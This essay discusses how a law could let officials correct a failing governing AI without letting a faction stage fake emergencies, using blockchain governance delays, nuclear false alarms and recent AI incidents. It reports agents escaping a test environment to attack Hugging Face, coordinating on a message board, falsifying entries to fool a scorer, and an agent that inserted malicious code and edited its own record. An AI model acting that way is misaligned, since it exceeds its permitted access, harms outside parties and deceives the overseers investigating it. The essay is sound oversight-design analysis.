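Some crises are much harder to fake than others. If a faction could stage them all equally well, it would choose the one with the shortest legal wait, and the longer waits would not restrain it. If investigators could expose a false hospital blackout in two hours on average instead of ten, because they could telephone the hospitals, the best wait in the example above would fall from 16 hours to about six. The law should therefore base exemptions from waiting on how hard an emergency is to fake, rather than on its severity alone.

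### Pausing while investigators work

A pause can make a long wait acceptable by reducing *h*, the harm done each hour. Suppose a faulty rule does 200 units of harm an hour, caretaker mode cuts this to 2, and nine in ten emergencies are real. The pause then raises the best wait before a rewrite from zero to 40 hours and lowers the expected loss from 1,000 to 90.

That calculation assumes the pause causes no loss. If the pause adds 5 units of loss an hour, whether or not the emergency is real, the best wait is 27 hours and the expected loss is about 250, still a quarter of the loss from an immediate rewrite. Pausing first and rewriting later therefore seems better than waiting the same time before every action. This approach fails when the pause is what the faction wants.

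### Where the model is too simple

Harm rarely arrives at a steady rate. A hospital with three days of generator fuel may suffer little for three days and then lose many patients in an hour. Waiting could be safe until shortly before the fuel runs out, but it should end then even if investigators haven't finished. A flaw that lets thieves empty an account does most of its damage in the first minutes, so waiting an hour could allow nearly as much loss as waiting a week.

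The rate of exposure also falls over time, because investigators find clumsy frauds early and the ones that survive are harder to detect. Brazil's forged Cohen Plan went unexposed for eight years. If half of all fakes were undetectable, no wait could reduce the table's expected loss to less than 500. If the delay is fixed, a faction also knows exactly how long its forgery has to hold up, so it may forge better evidence for a two-day wait than for a two-hour one.

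A failing AI could use the time as well, for instance to alter its records. This is another reason to pause it and secure the logs before the wait begins.

The most doubtful assumption is that a fake emergency does no harm once it is exposed. For that to be true, someone has to notice the fraud and someone has to be able to stop the correction. Real delays have failed because these conditions were not met.

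### Beanstalk's one-day wait

Real thieves have tested such delays in blockchain programs that protect money. Nobody designed those programs for a governing AI, so we can only infer from their record how delays would work for one.

Beanstalk issued Bean, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited assets in Beanstalk received votes on changes to its software. According to *Hack Analysis*, written by gmhacker.eth for the security company Immunefi, an ordinary proposal could take effect only after voting closed. An emergency route let a proposal take effect during voting if a day had passed since its submission and at least two-thirds of the votes supported it.

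In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals, one to transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker and one to send $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official donation address. A day later the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the whole transaction is void unless the borrower repays them within it. Depositing the borrowed money gave the attacker 79 per cent of the votes, according to Halborn, a blockchain security firm. The attacker used those votes to approve the theft through the emergency route, then withdrew the deposit and repaid the loans, all in one transaction.

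Press reports such as Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) gave the total loss, but the attacker kept much less. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), from the project's developers, puts the theft of users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens at about $77 million. Most of the difference was those tokens, which the team destroyed.

The attacker did not have to stage a crisis, because the emergency route required votes and a day's wait but no evidence of an emergency.

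Halborn says the one-day delay was meant to let people prevent this kind of attack, but the proposal "apparently went unnoticed". People could have used the delay to examine the proposal but not the voters, because the decisive votes did not exist until the last moment. Even somebody watching the vote might have been reassured. The ordinary route would have stopped this method, because nobody could add votes after voting closed and a flash loan cannot last from one transaction to the next.

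Beanstalk later handed control of its software to nine signers, any five of whom can act. Under Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, the signers must check during the voting period that each proposal does what its description says, and cancel it if it does not. Votes count only if the voter already held them when voting opened. A two-thirds majority can still pass a proposal after 24 hours, but only if the signers have not cancelled it.

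In an emergency, the signers can also change the software without a vote. The rules limit these changes to fixing bugs and security flaws, exclude anything to do with Beanstalk's economic health, and require a report afterwards. The signers are anonymous so that it is harder for outsiders to corrupt them, but Beanstalk acknowledges that they could conspire.

### Arbitrum's two speeds

The most developed rules on waiting are for Ethereum's rollups. A rollup is a separate network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, which holds users' deposits. Many rollups have a security council, a small committee that can change the software quickly if something goes wrong.

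Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, has a twelve-member council. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets nine members make any software change with no delay, but only in "a true security emergency", and they must publish an explanation afterwards. Nine members can also approve routine changes, but these must wait eight days, then a period in which anyone can dispute the rollup's results, then three more days. With the dispute period Arbitrum was using in April 2026, the total is about 17 days. A comparable change proposed by the token holders takes at least 42 days.

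The same nine people can therefore act immediately or after seventeen days, depending on whether they call the change an emergency. A captured council would call every change an emergency. The token holders can remove a member or reduce the council's powers, but not before an immediate change has taken effect. Elections replace half the council at a time, and the constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organisation, because four could block every decision.

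The council used its emergency power in April 2026 after a theft from another project, Kelp DAO. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council temporarily changed a core program so that it could transfer the thief's coins, as though the thief had sent them, to an address nobody controls. This froze about 30,766 ether, worth some $71 million of the $292 million stolen, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026). Only a further governance decision can release the coins.

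Users on the Arbitrum forum mostly welcomed the result, and one argued that waiting for a full vote would have lost the money. Several also asked what would stop the council from using the same method in a less clear case, since it had published no criteria for using it. The theft was real and the council only froze the proceeds, but it could have used the same power to move anyone's coins. A governing AI's corrector would not have a true stop-only power if the constitution gave it general access and relied on it to do no more than pause the system.

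The council acted more slowly a month later. Early on 22 May, the Arbitrum Foundation told it about a flaw in the program that enforces the waiting period on ordinary changes. No funds were at risk, and although the council could have acted at once, it reviewed the problem and finished the repair about 66 hours later, on the evening of 24 May. The formula also gives a long wait when delay does so little harm, though the council may have spent some of the 66 hours preparing the repair and collecting signatures.

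### Exempting only faults that software can prove

L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, rates them in three stages. The table combines the rules in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* with the summary in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025).

| Stage | When the council may overrule the software | Notice that users get of other changes |
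|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whenever a simple majority agrees | No minimum |
| 1 | Whenever 75 per cent agree, on a council of at least eight | At least 7 days for changes from outside the council |
| 2 | Only when the software can prove a fault | At least 30 days |

Stage 2 limits the attacker's choice of crisis. The council may still change the software instantly, but only in response to a fault that anyone can verify on the blockchain. L2BEAT's example is the rollup Polygon zkEVM, which enters an emergency mode if somebody submits two valid proofs of different results for the same transactions. The two results cannot both be right, so the proof system must be broken. A speech or a forged report cannot produce that contradiction, so *p* should stay close to 1 for the only class of emergency exempt from waiting.

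Something similar might be possible for a governing AI. Two teams could write separate programs to apply the same rationing rules to the same meter readings. If their outputs differed on which districts should get power, at least one program would be wrong, and the constitution could allow an immediate switch to a fixed rota. Forged readings would not trigger the exemption, because both programs would receive the same false data and should produce the same output.

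But if the rule itself were faulty and required the system to cut off the hospitals, two correct programs would both do so, and correction would have to wait despite the emergency. Limiting instant correction to provable faults reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies. It also doesn't stop a dishonest engineer from planting a bug to be discovered later, so the law would still have to limit what the corrector may do once the fault is proven.

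Whether Stage 2 is safer than Stage 1 depends on the software. In its longer explanation of the framework (2025), L2BEAT draws on Buterin's calculation and advises a team to give up the council's discretion only when the danger from people with special powers exceeds the danger from bugs. A new, poorly tested program can meet every Stage 2 requirement and still be very unsafe. By the same reasoning, a council might start with the power to stop a new governing AI on suspicion, and later be limited to stopping it for provable faults if the AI has worked properly for a long time. But the council may not want to give up its broader power when the time comes.

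The notice periods in the table, like Compound's two days, let users withdraw their money before an unwanted change takes effect. A citizen can't withdraw from the national grid, so thirty days' notice of a bad rewrite would be useless to her unless someone could stop the rewrite.

### Working out how long an objection takes

Many rollups already rely on a verification delay in normal operation. An optimistic rollup accepts a claimed result unless somebody proves it false during a challenge period. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, published in April 2026, explains how L2BEAT sets the minimum length of that period. L2BEAT bases it on how long an honest challenger would need under attack, without estimating losses or the chance of fraud.

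The usual minimum wait had been seven days. If the people running most of the computers that maintain Ethereum conspired to suppress a challenge, the honest users would need about six days to notice, agree on a version of the network that excluded the conspirators, and switch to it. That left one day for the challenge.

L2BEAT reduced the minimum to five days for Stage 1 rollups, because defending them against such a conspiracy made little sense while a council could change their software instantly. One of the five days allows for an attacker who pays to keep the challenge out. On L2BEAT's pessimistic estimate, a challenger willing to pay about $14 million could get through within a day against an attacker spending $100 billion. The other four allow for network failures, and are eight times as long as the worst one Ethereum has had. The minimum for Stage 2 rollups is still seven days.

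This method suits a governing AI because *p* and *A* would mostly be guesses. Its designers could add up the time that auditors need to get the logs, compare them with independent readings and reach the people who can stop the correction, then allow extra time for obstruction. They could measure most of these times in drills. The method does not account for the harm done by waiting, so the formula is still useful as a check. If a proper investigation takes a week and the failure kills people every hour, the country needs a pause or a faster investigation.

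A wait can also end early when independent evidence agrees. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, Base, another rollup, requires five days for a result supported by one proof but only one day if two different kinds of proof support it, one from secure hardware and the other mathematical. In the illustrative model, if agreement between separate sources raised *p* from 0.9 to 0.999, the best wait at 1 unit of harm an hour would fall from 47 hours to almost nothing.

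The waiting period should arguably also pause while nobody can object. *Reducing challenge times in rollups* proposes a program that would check whether anyone had been suppressing transactions on Ethereum. If it could show with high confidence that nobody had, a much shorter challenge period would be safe. For a governing AI, hours when the auditor's office had no electricity or soldiers were holding the auditor should not count toward a two-day wait.

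### Watchers who can say no

Anyone can check an optimistic rollup's results if its software is public, but some rollups let only approved people file a challenge. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how a seven-day wait can then fail. An attacker bribes four members of the security council to do nothing, submits a false result, waits a week and takes all the deposits. The other members may see what is happening but lack the votes to intervene. Requiring more votes to intervene makes the attack easier, because if all thirteen members of a council had to agree, the attacker would need to bribe only one.

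A veto should need fewer votes than a correction. If any three of nine watchers could veto a correction, a faction would have to capture seven of them to prevent a veto, but it could protect a faulty system by capturing only three. A milder rule would let a single watcher extend the wait once, by a day, and still require three votes for a veto.

Letting anyone object avoids the problem of bribed watchers but invites abuse. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* notes that an older system for challenging results was vulnerable to severe delays if anyone could use it, and that its replacement requires large deposits to discourage abuse. A citizen who needed a large deposit to object to a false emergency would probably stay silent. A governing AI's constitution might instead let anyone submit evidence but allow only the watchers to extend the wait.

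The same L2BEAT proposal, from December 2025, would require a Stage 1 rollup to remain safe even if its council never acted again. L2BEAT worried that some projects named council members as a backup for work the members might be unable to do in time. A critic replied that this requirement belonged in a later stage. The equivalent for a governing AI would be a rewrite that lapsed at the end of the wait unless the watchers had confirmed the emergency. If the watchers did not respond, the rewrite would lapse whether or not the emergency was real.

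Watchers with no other power are less tempting to capture. The Ethereum Name Service, which registers names for blockchain addresses, has a council that can cancel malicious proposals. ENS DAO's *Security Council* says the council cannot propose or amend anything. Under alextnetto.eth's proposal to create the council, anyone may end its authority after two years. Lido, the deposit service whose pauses last 21 days, lets users who object to a decision delay it for up to 45 days by locking up their own tokens, according to Lido's *Dual Governance*. A delay that long would be far too slow for a hospital blackout, but it might suit a permanent rewrite proposed while the system is safely paused.

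Watchers also need practice and a reason to keep watching. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks members to be reachable in an emergency and to take part in security drills. A council that sees only honest proposals for years may stop reading them carefully, and its members may leave or lose their funding. In 2026 Scroll's *Governance Update* proposed to dissolve the rollup's security council and give control to a group of administrators. If a government could disband a governing AI's watchers through an ordinary budget cut, a faction could do so months before it declared an emergency, leaving the two-day wait in the constitution but no watchers to review proposals during it.

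## How to tell a real failure from a staged one

A two-day wait is useful only if the watchers can learn something in two days. In the electricity example, they would start with an accusation, a blackout, and records that come mostly from the governing AI. There is little research on this stage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an AI that has escaped human control into detection, verification, response and recovery, but his framework leaves out the first two. He argues that the response should still work when detection and verification work badly. That makes sense if the AI really is out of control, but a response that works without verification also suits a faction faking an emergency.

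### What would count as a failure

"Loss of control" is too vague a trigger for emergency correction, because a minister with the power to declare the emergency could choose whichever definition suited him. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works and found definitions so varied that it compared concrete scenarios instead, by how much harm they did and how hard they were to interrupt.

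Investigators could check whether the hospitals lost power, whether a command from the governing AI cut it, and whether the system's approved rules called for that command given the readings it had received. If they did, the system followed a bad rule, which may still need urgent repair. If they did not, either the system malfunctioned or somebody interfered with it.

The same blackout could have at least four causes:

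| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The system or its rules are faulty | True readings, a genuine command, and a copy of the system that repeats the mistake | Switch to the backup and repair the system |
| An operator ordered it | An instruction from an authorised account | Reverse the instruction and suspend the operator |
| An intruder sent the command | A command that the system never computed | Lock the intruder out |
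| Somebody fed the system false readings | Readings that disagree with the hospitals' own meters | Restore the true readings |

Opponents of emergency powers argue that only the AI's own failure can justify an emergency correction. If so, only a faulty system or rule clearly justifies one. But a fault and a deception can both contribute to the same emergency. A system that cuts off power to hospitals because of one crude forgery has a weakness that engineers should fix, even though somebody else caused the blackout.

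Investigators have mistaken one cause for another before. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the damage looked like faulty equipment. Attackers also leave false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

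### The AI as witness and accused

The governing AI may have more information than anyone else about what it did and why, but it is also the party accused of failing. If the law gives weight to its denial, a failed system can block its own correction, but if the law ignores the denial, a working system cannot expose a minister who falsely claims it has failed.

A bare denial shouldn't count for much. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all accusations of failure are true. A working system denies a false accusation 99 per cent of the time, and a failing one denies a true accusation 60 per cent of the time. After a denial, the chance that the system is failing drops only from 50 to 38 per cent. If a failing system denies accusations as often as a working one, the denial provides no information.

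The AI can help more by pointing to evidence that people can check without relying on it. Suppose it reports that a hospital still has power, and a call to the hospital gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If the hospital confirms that it has power, the chance that the accusation is true falls from 50 to 5 per cent. But a failing AI might name only the hospitals that still have power, so investigators should also call some that they choose at random.

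This suggests letting the AI supply leads but giving it no vote and no power to delay a pause. A confession from the AI calls for the same caution, because a working system that has received false readings may report that it made a mistake, and a faction that has tampered with the system could make it confess to anything.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly asks Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action would be harmful or irreversible. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has compromised its chain of command, it should stop helping and become passive, but even then it generally should not use deception or sabotage.

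Anthropic did not write these rules for a governing AI. If they applied to one, it could tell the state auditor that the minister's emergency looked false, but it could not use force or trickery to stop him, so people outside the system would need the power to block an unlawful rewrite of the AI. Passivity is also more dangerous in a governing AI than in a chatbot, because hospitals still need electricity while the system refuses to cooperate. It would therefore need to fall back to a caretaker mode that keeps essential services running.

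### An agent that edited its own record

Recent tests give reasons not to rely on an AI's account of itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026.

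Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. A human maintainer rejected the code.

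The tests show that an agent may alter the history an investigator would later read. They do not show that the agent meant to deceive officials. AISI wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviours", but was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Nobody has reported that the attempts did any real harm. AISI found out because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, not because an agent reported it.

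### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long attribution can take. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to break into a program through a specified weakness. Some agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

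| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around the same time, an OpenAI team notices unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cyber test and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store and shuts the store down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
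| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent whose operator it does not know |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
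| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and three outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who the attacker was, by closing the security holes, replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. OpenAI's agents were not identified as the attacker until a week after the intrusion ended, and the detailed reports came out more than five weeks after that. If a governing AI had caused similar damage, officials could have paused it in time, but a two-day wait would have ended before anyone knew whom to correct.

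Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The emergency was missed in the weeks before the breach. Staff responded to some of the signals but treated each as a smaller problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

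### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It could work out what the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity, but could not tell which model was involved or who was running it. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), used the agent's own logs from an outside computing service and covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

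OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the proof. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but connected them to the attack almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own evidence.

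The first public account needed revision. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to the August report, the alert of 19 July came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and these attacks had not contributed to the breach of Hugging Face. In late July, OpenAI added that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on other services.

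The explanation of the agents' motive changed too. In July, OpenAI thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions, and Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already knew their tasks were impossible. The initial account also described a single system straying, while the later one described about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

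Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and also had 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

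OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their account gives a formal start date of 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research prototype that had led the attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they judged that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

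Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. In a footnote, they acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. A government that might have staged the incident itself would have much stronger reasons than OpenAI to limit an inquiry.

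It is also hard to blame the breach on a faulty model alone. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, some tasks were impossible by mistake, and its staff had let the tests continue after warnings. Some agents attacked Hugging Face after receiving assignments from other agents. One researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases during training, which might explain why they complied. If a similar breach involved a governing AI, a faction could cite only the facts that supported the correction it wanted.

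### How officers recognised nuclear false alarms

Military officers have had to judge much more dangerous alarms within minutes. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft meant to carry the president in a nuclear war. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. The attack on the screens was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system.

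On 3 June 1980, American command posts again received warnings of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The reported missile counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors showed no attack. Engineers kept the equipment running in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning returned three days later. They traced it to a failed computer chip that put twos in place of zeros in routine messages.

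The Soviet case depended more on one man. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not trust the new system. After his report, ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

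In 1979 and 1980 the independent sensors protected people because the error was in the computers, not in the satellites or radars. That supports giving separate sources of evidence to the people who can declare an emergency under a governing AI, but a faction, unlike a faulty chip, could forge the second source too. Petrov's reasoning is even easier to defeat, since plotters who knew that five missiles looked implausible would stage a more plausible attack. He could also doubt the alarm without losing anything he wanted, unlike a minister who needs an emergency.

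### Synthetic proof of a crisis

Forging a second source is becoming easier. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and American share prices briefly dipped. The local fire department soon confirmed that there had been no explosion.

A hoax in England in December 2025 is closer to a manufactured emergency. After a small earthquake in Lancashire, people shared a picture, probably AI-generated, that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge. Inspectors found no damage, and the line reopened after about an hour and a half. The picture was persuasive partly because there had been a real earthquake.

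Network Rail responded well by taking a reversible precaution on weak evidence and then sending people to look at the bridge. The inspectors didn't have to determine who had made the picture or whether it was synthetic. Inspection works less well for an alleged fault inside an AI, because the main evidence is in records that few people can interpret. A faction that wanted to fake such a fault might find a table of false meter readings more useful than a video.

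Synthetic media can also make people doubt genuine evidence. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months after a stroke when the government released a video of him at New Year 2019. His critics suggested it was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited doubts about his fitness to govern. Nobody has shown that the video was fake, and Bongo later appeared in public. If a governing AI really failed, officials who wanted to protect it could likewise dismiss footage of hospitals without power as synthetic.

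### Triggers that outsiders can observe

The automatic limits described earlier respond to facts that many people can check, such as a hospital losing power. If the law required such facts for every declaration, a minister could not declare an emergency based on a secret log alone. A duty to act on such facts could also reduce missed emergencies. If OpenAI had been required to stop its tests whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, it might have stopped them in May.

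But these facts usually show the harm and not its cause, so they can justify a pause but not a rewrite. If a governing AI gradually began hiding its decisions from the auditor, outsiders might have nothing to observe until it was too late.

### Records held by several parties

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows. If the auditor, the courts and the opposition each received the latest fingerprint every hour, the grid office could not change last week's records without all of them noticing.

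Such a log can prove that nobody has changed an entry since it was recorded, but not that the entry, such as a meter reading, was true. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found entries that agents had falsified while working. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

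Investigators can catch false entries by comparing records from different places, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with the stolen credentials. The grid office's log might show that the system cut a hospital's supply at 9.14 p.m., while the hospital's own meter shows that the supply never stopped. This only works if the records exist before the crisis and somebody is allowed to compare them. Missing entries are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove fraud. Most of the OpenAI transcripts lacked some activity, partly because of routine resets.

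### A second AI as examiner

People may need another AI to read the records in time. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its logs in hours, which would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on its own computers. SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, advises others to test such a model before they need one. It also warns that an AI attacker "leaves behind evidence it partly invented".

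Wijk and colleagues had less choice and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check by hand.

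The model that examines a governing AI's logs should come from a different developer, and the auditor should test it regularly on logs that contain known faults. Even then, two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake, or the same forged log may fool both. The examiner's developer might also want the contract to replace the governing AI. So the examiner should have to cite specific log entries that people can check, and its verdict alone should not count as proof.

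### Reproducing the fault

Investigators could give an isolated copy of the governing AI the same readings and see whether it cuts the hospitals' supply again. If it does, they could replace the readings with the hospitals' own figures. If the copy then behaves correctly, that would suggest somebody supplied false data, while another cut would suggest a fault in the system or its rules. If the copy never repeats the command, they should look for an intruder or an operator's instruction.

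A negative result can mislead when the fault is rare. If it affects one decision in a thousand at random, a hundred trials will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave better than it did in use. A dishonest engineer could plant a real bug, which testers could reproduce every time without learning who put it there.

Containing a system can make this kind of test impossible. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the models related to its research prototype and locked away their weights. That was a reasonable precaution, but it kept the outside investigators from questioning the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. When officials pause a governing AI, the law should require them to keep a sealed, exact copy for examiners where it cannot issue commands and the grid office cannot alter it.

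### Investigation and punishment afterwards

Some frauds will pass every quick check. A later inquiry can interview the engineers, trace payments and compare records that nobody had time to read on the first evening. But the truth can take years to come out, as it did with President Yoon's drone flights and the Cohen Plan.

Like the most dangerous officials in Gross's model, plotters who expect to control the courts have little reason to fear prison. Suppose that courts would convict 90 per cent of the people who staged an emergency and failed to take control, but none of those who succeeded. Plotters with a 70 per cent chance of success would face a 27 per cent chance of conviction. If other safeguards cut their chance of success to 10 per cent, their chance of conviction would rise to 81 per cent. Punishment is therefore useful alongside a stop-only power or an independent declarer, but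 it would be a poor substitute for either.

The law should punish people who knowingly deceive the declarers, but not declarers who make an honest mistake. If an engineer could go to prison for reporting a fault that turned out to be harmless, she might stay silent about a serious one. But it is hard to prove that somebody knew an emergency was false, especially if the plotters only exaggerated a real problem.

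Investigators also need access that the suspect cannot restrict. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the same kind of access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. For a governing AI, that right would have to cover the minister's messages and the grid office's instructions as well as the AI's logs, because an inquiry that could examine only the AI would be unlikely to find the people who framed it.
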